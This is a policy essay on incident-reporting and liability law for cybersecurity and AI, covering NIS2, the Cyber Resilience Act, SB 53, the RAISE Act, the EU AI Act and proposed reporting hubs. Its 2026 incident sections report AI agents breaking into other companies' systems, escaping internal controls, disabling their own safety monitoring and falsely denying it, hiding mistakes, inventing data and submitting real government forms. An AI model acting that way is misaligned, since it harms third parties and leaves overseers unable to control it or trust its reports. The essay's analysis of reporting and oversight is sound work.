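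NIS2 treats failure to report more severely than CIRCIA does. Failing to notify authorities of a significant incident always counts as a serious infringement, and authorities must consider how far the organisation cooperated when they choose a penalty. The directive leaves L, the liability for the flaw, largely unchanged and relies on K. Article 30 gives voluntary reports, including reports of near misses, a little more protection. They cannot result in "any additional obligations upon the notifying entity", with an exception for criminal investigations.

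The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that make connected products, including software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report "any actively exploited vulnerability contained in the product with digital elements" once they become aware of it (Springlex, *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, 2024), as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or about a month after the fuller notification for an incident.

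Like NIS2, Article 17(4) of the Cyber Resilience Act provides that the mere act of notification "shall not subject the notifying natural or legal person to increased liability" (EUR-Lex). But Article 16(3) requires the national response team to pass relevant information to the market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with the law. CIRCIA, by contrast, restricts how regulators can use a report. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and if it delays, the response team can tell them itself.

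| | CIRCIA | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Critical infrastructure companies, as the final rule defines them | Essential and important organisations | Manufacturers of connected products |
| What they must report | Substantial incidents and ransom payments | Significant incidents | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| Can a litigant use the report in court? | No | No express bar | No express bar |
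| Can a regulator act on the report? | Generally not, if the report is its only source | Yes | Yes |
| Are the duties in force? | Not yet | Yes, through national laws | Since 11 September 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers incidents and some vulnerabilities. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a newly discovered vulnerability triggers the duty only if there is reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it. This gives manufacturers an incentive to keep few logs, since one with logs as limited as Google's were for the Google+ bug may never have enough evidence to be required to report.

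Article 15 lets manufacturers report unexploited flaws and near misses voluntarily, with the same assurance about liability. The EU's new reporting platform does not yet accept such reports, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, plans to accept them in a later phase.

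The Act also covers AI products unevenly. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, it does not cover software that people use only through a browser, but it can cover an app that runs on the user's device, along with any servers the app needs to work. The Act might therefore cover a flaw in a chatbot when people use it through a phone app but not when they use the website.

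### State laws that reward precautions

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 protects companies that follow good security practice. A company has a defence against negligence and similar claims over a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised standard, such as the Cybersecurity Framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract. What counts as an adequate programme depends on the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

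Texas's 2025 law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees and gives them less protection. A business that had a suitable programme at the time of the breach does not have to pay exemplary damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, but the victim can still recover the actual loss. To qualify, businesses with fewer than 20 employees need little more than password rules and staff training, while those with 100 or more must follow a full standard such as NIST's.

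Neither benefit depends on disclosure. Two pharmacies with the same security programme get the same help in court, even if only one of them promptly warned its competitors about an incident. At most, the benefits encourage disclosure indirectly, because recognised standards usually call for an incident response plan, and a good plan includes whom to tell.

Lower liability does make it easier for other rules to produce disclosure. Suppose a defence cuts L from $100 million to $20 million in the earlier example, but the report itself gets no protection. Silence then costs 0.2 × (20 + 20 + 10) = $10 million and reporting costs 0.8 × 20 + 10 = $26 million, so the company still stays silent. But a concealment penalty of just over $100 million would now make it report, whereas with L at $100 million the penalty would have to exceed $340 million.

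A company also needs records of its security to prove that it followed a standard, and those records may show its failures. California's new compulsory security audits, whose first audit period begins in 2027, raise a similar problem. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte warns that companies rarely prepare their existing audits under legal privilege, so regulators and litigants may be able to obtain them. It advises clients to find and fix gaps before conducting the formal audit under privilege.

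### Protection for outsiders who find flaws

Outside researchers discover many vulnerabilities. In the United States, these researchers have long worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers, under which prosecutors can bring charges and companies can sue. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money does not qualify.

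This policy protects the researcher's conduct. The European provisions on voluntary reports also apply to outsiders, but they protect only the act of reporting, so a researcher who broke a hacking law to find the flaw could still face charges. The American policy, however, does not bind state prosecutors or companies, and the department can withdraw it.

Many companies therefore publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that authorises certain tests, and promise not to sue anyone who follows its rules. Some also pay for reports through schemes called bug bounties.

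These arrangements were developed for computer security, and much AI research does not fit them. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, or shows that it favours job applicants of one race, may not have bypassed a security control. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit such research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

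In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the academic paper behind the campaign, Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for a legal commitment not to sue good-faith researchers and a technical commitment not to block their testing by suspending their accounts. Klyman and colleagues want Congress to write a safe harbour into law because several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government required it.

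Klyman and colleagues also maintain that safety testing creates no additional risk, since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim seems too strong. A researcher's request for weapon instructions looks much like a criminal's, and a published jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) will work for anyone until the developer blocks it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people sometimes post jailbreaks irresponsibly on social media, and suggest that confusing reporting channels are partly to blame.

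HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in 2026. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, promises not to sue, and relaxes terms of service that would forbid the work. The promise covers only that company's systems, but the same jailbreak often works on several developers' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), another paper that Longpre led, therefore calls for standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer.

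*FLARE-AI* presents a tool for doing this and surveys 12 existing reporting systems. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and a researcher who found a flaw affecting several developers had to fill in several forms. Only one system gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. A company's promise not to sue is of little use in such cases, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime.

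Outside finders put pressure on companies by raising q, the chance that a flaw emerges without a report. In the earlier example, with no protection and a $20 million penalty for concealment, a company reports only if q exceeds about 69%. If protection cuts r to 0.1, the threshold falls to about 15%. Outsiders who raise q from 10% to 20% would therefore lead the company to report if the law protected its report, but not otherwise.

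The pressure is much greater once an outsider has found a particular flaw. Security researchers commonly tell the company first and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. With publication almost certain, silence costs the company about $130 million and reporting $90 million, so it discloses even without protection. In Europe, an outsider can also trigger the duty to report. If someone tells a national response team about a flaw that attackers are exploiting, the team must inform the manufacturer. Once the manufacturer is reasonably certain that the exploitation is real, it has 24 hours to send its early warning.

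Outsiders can do this only for flaws they can observe. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, but usually only the developer can see how a model behaved on internal systems or what went wrong in an unpublished test.

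## What AI companies must report and what they have disclosed

Governments depend on AI developers to report failures that only the developers can see. California and the European Union already require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents, and New York will from January 2027. These duties mostly apply to very serious harm. AI companies disclosed dozens of less serious incidents in 2026, most of which they probably had no legal duty to report.

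### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. These "frontier developers" must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
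- harm from a catastrophe in which a model, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Deception by an AI system is the only behavior that can require a report before anyone has been harmed, and deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and copied its files, the agent's developer would probably not have to report the break-in unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

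If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to report, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but don't face that penalty. In the earlier comparison of costs, a $1 million penalty with a 20% chance of exposure adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of not reporting.

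SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, but the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not stop a regulator from acting on a report or a plaintiff from seeking it in discovery, and it preserves all existing rights and remedies. If an employee who works on serious risks tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them. This protection makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent, because an employee may report what it has not.

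New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four categories of incident as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion.

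Developers will report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office must consider passing each report to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not let private individuals sue over a failure to report, but people harmed by a model keep any claims they already have. Like SB 53, the Act exempts reports from public-records requests and does not restrict their use in court.

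### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a model's discrimination against job applicants might qualify.

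Developers can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten, and most other serious harm within fifteen.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, the same as the heavier concealment penalty in the earlier example.

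Under the code, a signatory's report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but a court or regulator can still use the facts in the report.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
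| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
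| Can a litigant use the report? | No express bar | No express bar | No express bar |

McGregor observes that the European and Californian reporting duties cover only the most serious cases, and that governments have not yet built systems to collect and analyse AI incidents on a large scale.

### What federal law covers

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by AI models. According to a Reuters explainer that CNA published in September 2026, a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in a test unless the case exposes personal data, matters to investors, harms consumers or falls under the rules of a particular industry. Members of Congress have proposed broader duties but have not enacted any.

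McGregor offers a political explanation. Governments have long collected information about security flaws, and most people accept that this benefits both companies and the public. A federal catalogue of harms caused by AI would also help people sue powerful companies, so those companies have more reason to oppose it. The federal consumer product safety agency had to fight for its authority to publish data about hazardous products, and that authority is still contested. Regulators have no comparable tradition of tracking harm caused by software's outputs.

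The Trump administration has also preferred voluntary commitments. In late September, the heads of six AI companies signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding".

Securities law fills part of the gap by requiring publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule covers incidents that jeopardise the company's own systems or information. If a developer's AI agent broke into someone else's system, the victim might have to disclose the breach but the developer might not, unless the incident was material to the developer's investors for another reason.

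The rule also does not apply to most private companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*, Anthropic warns investors in the filing of possible investigations and enforcement actions. Investors can sue over serious omissions from such a filing, so a company preparing to list has a new reason to disclose incidents it might otherwise keep private.

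All 50 US states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and some federal laws add duties for industries such as healthcare and finance. These laws were written mainly for organisations that hold personal data. If an AI agent copies patient records from a hospital, the hospital usually has to notify the patients, but it may not know about the breach unless the agent's developer tells it.

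Under consumer-protection law, the FTC can act against a company that deceives customers about the safety of its products, including by making misleading claims about safeguards or concealing known weaknesses. But this law does not require companies to report each incident to a government agency.

### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidance introduces two terms, according to National Law Review. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach limits their operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep it under human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created an imminent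 or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the command by itself would not make it a control incident. They did this to distinguish between agents that depart from their instructions and agents that an outsider has manipulated.

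An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, while a control incident is caused by an AI system. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting strangers.

Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident need not affect anyone outside the developer. This makes the definition much broader than SB 53's, but the guidance is voluntary. Companies that follow it would notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, make the reports that existing law requires, and then share further details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA.

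Under the guidance, companies should also keep detailed logs and write an account of what went wrong, but it does not mention legal privilege. National Law Review advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, and expects the guidance to become a benchmark for reasonable care. A company may therefore look careless if it ignores the guidance, even though the records it would create by following it may become evidence for a plaintiff.

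TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, argues that the guidance focuses on organisations training or testing agents and offers too little to those whose systems the agents enter. The writer sells security services to such organisations, but the criticism is fair because a victim with good logs can discover an incident that the developer has missed.

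### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that earlier that month its agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled some safety systems for a test the agents were taking part in, and the agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems for three days, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. Senators drafted a bill on developers' duty of care, and other companies came under pressure to look for similar events.

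In June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, and OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days later. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to notice the breach, so they do not measure how long it knew before telling the government.

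On 16 September, OpenAI promised to investigate and report cases in which its models acted against human intentions. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) describes the first six, in which models hid mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the internet without permission. OpenAI soon added that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government sites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but did not consider any of these events a breach. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

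Four days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. In one case, the agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News covered both in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases come closer to SB 53's deception category than most of the others, but OpenAI would have had to report them only if they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

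Anthropic found most of its cases by searching its records. In July it began reviewing transcripts of its models' tests, starting with tests of their hacking skills, and disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies. In September it disclosed a fourth attack, from January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic notified the affected organisation and arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four attacks independently.

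Anthropic then widened its search to less serious events, and on 9 October published a report on models that had interacted with real websites in unintended ways. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but found the real form online and submitted it. The State Department said an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. Anthropic had identified the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October.

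On 18 July, another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. A spam filter caught the message before any investigator saw it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, so whether this was a control incident depends on how much weight the definition gives to implicit limits. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

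People outside the companies found other incidents. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, told the Canadian government in September about attempts to hack a website run by the national archive. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI agents, but Transluce could not confidently link them to the company. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, disclosed unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*.

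| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | July | OpenAI | Public: same month |
| Access to Australian Medicare files by an OpenAI agent | June | OpenAI | Government: 84 days |
| Attempts to hack a Canadian archive, possibly by OpenAI agents | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | Government: 123 and 111 days |
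| Fourth attack by an Anthropic model | January | Anthropic | Public: about eight months |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic model | May and August | Anthropic | Government: over four months for the first, five to ten weeks for the rest |
| False police tip by an Anthropic model | 18 July | Anthropic | Police: 81 days |

Slow detection explains much of the delay in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. If SB 53 had covered the incident, Anthropic would have met its 15-day deadline, which starts at discovery. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline. Meeting that deadline would have saved about six days, but an earlier search could have saved more than two months.

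TechRadar counts roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and the Mitiga co-founder believes the true number of incidents is over 80. According to Mother Jones, Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or safeguards. Many probably happened in tests meant to provoke such behaviour, and most are not known to have caused tangible harm. The published cases are still a small selection, mostly chosen by the companies.

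### Why the companies disclosed

About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. The owner of a website can often see what an agent did there, so the developer has to consider that someone else might reveal it. Most of these incidents also caused little damage that anyone could sue over.

The earlier formula shows why both facts matter. Suppose an incident creates a liability of $1 million, would cause $10 million in reputational damage, and has a 50% chance of becoming public if the company doesn't report it. If the penalty for concealment is $20 million and the company has an 80% chance of being held liable after reporting, the expected cost of reporting is 0.8 × 1 + 10 = $10.8 million. The expected cost of silence is 0.5 × (1 + 20 + 10) = $15.5 million, so the company would report even without legal protection. If the liability were $100 million, reporting would cost $90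 million and silence $65 million, so the company would stay silent. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the disclosures of 2026 are weak evidence of how companies would treat incidents that injured people.

The formula explains less about incidents inside a company that outsiders were unlikely to discover. OpenAI and Anthropic may have thought these disclosures served the public or would earn trust. AI Central suspects self-interest, since warnings about powerful models can attract attention and build support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. But disclosure also had drawbacks. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved 5–10% of its computing power to safety monitoring, although it kept selling its existing products.

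The prospect of legal action could make companies more or less likely to disclose incidents. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that once a victim files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate and, if an offence is plausible, bring charges. That overstates the danger in the United States, where prosecutors can decline a case, but the Justice Department could still argue that a developer had recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI agent to commit a crime.

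### The FTC inquiry and the White House statement

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that in mid-October the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI.

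These inquiries are the main known legal consequence of the 2026 incidents so far. Other companies might conclude that publishing incidents invites investigation. But an investigation can also encourage disclosure, because a company that has to give investigators its internal records gains less by keeping the same events from the public.

The White House responded within hours of learning about the visa applications. President Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, on 4 October ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). On 9 October the task force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair any harm and cooperate with the authorities. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the task force as saying, "This notification and remediation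 process is not optional."

The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that the task force also said it would not tolerate late reports. The statement did not specify a penalty, a way to enforce the demand, or how serious an incident had to be to require a report, and a task force cannot create a general legal duty by announcing one.

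The government has other ways to apply pressure. It buys AI services, including from OpenAI under a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that its public positions on AI policy could lead to selective investigations or visa action against its staff. Such political retaliation could add far more to K, the cost of concealment in the formula, than SB 53's $1 million penalty. But retaliation is less predictable than the penalty, and a company that fears an agency may hesitate to tell it anything.

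At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing an incident-reporting process. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was considering making incident reports mandatory. Clayton also said that developers can't blame an autonomous agent. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk. In November the task force proposed relaxing some enforcement, and its full recommendations are due in February 2027.

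### The harms that companies keep to themselves

The companies' disclosures in 2026 mostly concerned agents that exceeded their instructions, and few of those incidents hurt anyone. Companies rarely contribute to McGregor's AI Incident Database, which also covers injuries, fraud and other harm to people. Legal discovery is a particular worry with records of such harm, because plaintiffs have to show harm to win damages and could use a company's own records as evidence.

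The legal risk has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other cases awaiting the outcome. Character.AI, which offered AI companions, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. McGregor expects this trend to make companies even more reluctant to record harm.

Many companies collect customer complaints, bug reports and records of flawed outputs, which can reveal the same problems without the companies calling them harms. McGregor recommends that companies also gather incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. This could make a company's products safer, but neither other developers nor the people harmed would learn about the original failure. McGregor suggests that governments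 start with AI security incidents, because companies already accept that kind of reporting, and add other harms later.

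## The case for offering AI companies legal protection

Supporters of legal protection want AI companies to report failures they are not legally required to report. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes the options of a developer that finds a dangerous new capability or a security flaw in its own model. The developer might tell the public, tell the government in confidence, or "quietly patch it up before release". Keeping quiet is often the least burdensome option, and supporters of protection want to change that while keeping reporting voluntary.

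### Why developers might need a reason to report

Croxton and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents mostly collect cases the media has already covered, which are probably a small fraction of all incidents. Events in 2026 are consistent with that estimate. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, AI companies disclosed some of their agents' breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them, and researchers have little chance of discovering what happens inside a developer's own network.

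Near misses are even easier to keep quiet. Suppose an agent finds a supplier's password in some test files and tries to log in to the supplier's system, but a second security check stops it. The agent has hurt nobody and taken nothing, so the Californian, New York and European reporting duties would probably not apply. Companies are asked to share such events under the American guidance of October 2026, but they can decline. Other developers would want to know about the attempt before one of their own agents tries the same thing on a supplier with weaker security. But the first developer's lawyers would worry that a plaintiff might later use a voluntary report to show that the company knew of the danger.

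The British government has noticed the same gap. On 12 October it said it would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It has yet to work out the details with Parliament and technical experts.

Supporters also worry that reporting first puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic published many of the incidents of 2026 and now face the FTC's inquiry, while a developer that never searched its old logs had less to publish and gave investigators fewer leads. Even if the disclosures did not cause the inquiry, a rival's lawyers may conclude that it is safer to let another company report first.

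Suppose two AI developers have each had a different near miss. Reporting one costs the reporting company $10 million in legal risk and bad publicity, and saves the other $12 million by helping it avoid an accident. If both report, each gains $2 million. If only one does, it loses $10 million and the other gains $12 million. Each company is therefore $10 million better off staying silent whatever the other does, so neither reports.

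Legal protection that cuts the cost of a report to $4 million makes mutual reporting more valuable, but each company still saves $4 million by staying silent and reading its rival's reports. Access therefore also has to depend on contribution, so that a company can read other reports only after filing its own. Then, if its rival reports, a developer gains $8 million by reporting and nothing by staying silent, so it reports. If the rival stays silent, the developer that reports loses $4 million instead of the $10 million it would lose without protection. Protection makes it less risky to report first, and restricted access gives the second company a reason to follow. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever a company loses something by reporting and the report mainly benefits its competitors.

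Officials in the Trump administration have made a version of this argument. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force on AI, as wanting a "candid and comprehensive" exchange between companies and the government that does not hold back development. Such an exchange is compatible with his view that developers are responsible for what their products do, as long as the law protects the report and does not remove liability for the conduct it describes.

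The case for legal protection is stronger for near misses than for injuries, because a near miss leaves no victim who needs the report to win compensation. Protection could still hurt a later victim. If an AI agent fails to break into one supplier's systems but breaks into another's a year later, the second supplier would want to use the report to show that the developer had already seen one attempt.

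### A confidential hub for reports

Croxton and colleagues want Congress to create a national AI Incident Reporting Hub that would take voluntary reports from companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public. The hub would use OECD definitions and accept reports of both actual harm and situations likely to lead to harm. These would include near misses and dangerous capabilities that a developer finds in testing, such as a model's ability to help someone make a chemical weapon.

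The proposal would place the hub at NIST, which does not punish companies. Croxton and colleagues compare this to aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. A developer could reveal its identity only to the hub's staff. The forms would require as little information as possible while leaving room for detail. Only government agencies could see sensitive information about how a system works, and the public would get a less detailed version of the data.

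Contributors might also see the hub's data earlier or in more detail than others. A company could refuse to let the hub share its report with other contributors, but it would lose its early access. This would address the free-riding problem in the example above. CISA 2015, by contrast, bars the government from demanding a company's cyber threat indicators in exchange for the government's. Congress would probably have to write an exception for the hub, because some reports of AI vulnerabilities would also count as indicators.

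The hub would give companies little legal protection. The proposal would protect employees from retaliation for reporting credible threats, but it offers companies no immunity from lawsuits and no rule keeping their reports out of discovery. Hub staff might share reports with the Justice Department and the FTC. Croxton and colleagues say the government should then take steps to "minimize retribution" against companies that came forward voluntarily, but do not specify the steps. They also expect companies to report because doing so builds public trust and earns favour with enforcement agencies, though companies cannot rely on that favour as they could on a statute.

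In the earlier example without protection, reporting costs $64 million more than silence, so early access to the hub's data would have to be worth more than that to make reporting worthwhile. For a near miss with little liability, access worth a few million dollars might be enough. The hub therefore seems better suited to collecting near misses and test results than accounts of serious harm.

Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. For comparison, they put the 2024 funding for CIRCIA, which is compulsory and needs a long rulemaking, at $73.9 million.

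### Sharing between companies

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security, according to SC Media's *Trump’s AI Action Plan pairs security push with regulatory rollback*. Other industries already have such centres. Dave Gerry, who runs the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, welcomed the idea as a sign that the government was taking an active part in security.

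The plan is a policy document, so it cannot protect members from lawsuits. A member that warned others about an attack on an AI system could rely on CISA 2015 while that law remains in force, because a method of defeating a security control is a cyber threat indicator. The law's liability shield and antitrust exemption might not cover a member that told competitors its model had started to hide mistakes from users, because that behaviour may not defeat any security control. Unless Congress widened the definition of a cyber threat indicator, members of a centre for AI companies would be safest sharing the kinds of information that security firms already exchange.

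By contrast, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, an industry draft of August 2026, sets deadlines for sharing but provides no legal protection. An industry scheme can offer little, because companies can promise not to sue one another but cannot bind a customer, a state attorney general or a court. Deadlines would make participants' reports more timely, and a company that missed one might damage its reputation with the others. But they would also create a record of when each company knew about a problem, which would be useful to a plaintiff. A company with a serious incident to report might therefore prefer not to join.

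### Gold Eagle

The government already runs one voluntary scheme that includes AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to set up a way for developers and essential services to share software vulnerabilities that AI models had found. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the cybersecurity agency manage the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, although Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not name them.

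AI models can find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several models may find the same one. If five developers' models find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use, the program's maker might receive five reports that describe it in different ways. Gold Eagle, which is voluntary, is meant to check that the flaw is real, combine the duplicates and tell the maker through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it also helps decide which flaws to fix first and get the fixes to the organisations that use the software.

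An AI developer that reports a flaw in someone else's program admits nothing about its own model, so it has little to fear from a lawsuit over the flaw. The software's maker has more to fear, because the report makes it aware of the flaw, and a customer later harmed by attackers could argue that it was too slow to act. A hospital that tells the clearinghouse which vulnerable programs it uses also reveals its own weaknesses. Mondaq therefore lists liability and confidentiality among the questions companies should consider before joining.

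Trump created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse by executive order, and an executive order cannot override privacy statutes or stop a customer from suing. Participants therefore depend largely on CISA 2015 for legal protection. That law covers software vulnerabilities well, but it may expire on 11 December. It also might not protect a company from lawsuits if the company sent details straight to the Treasury instead of through Homeland Security's system. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 may also protect some submissions to the government. CNA reports that industry regards CISA 2015 as a pillar of collective defence, and companies would probably want a longer renewal before they build routines around the clearinghouse.

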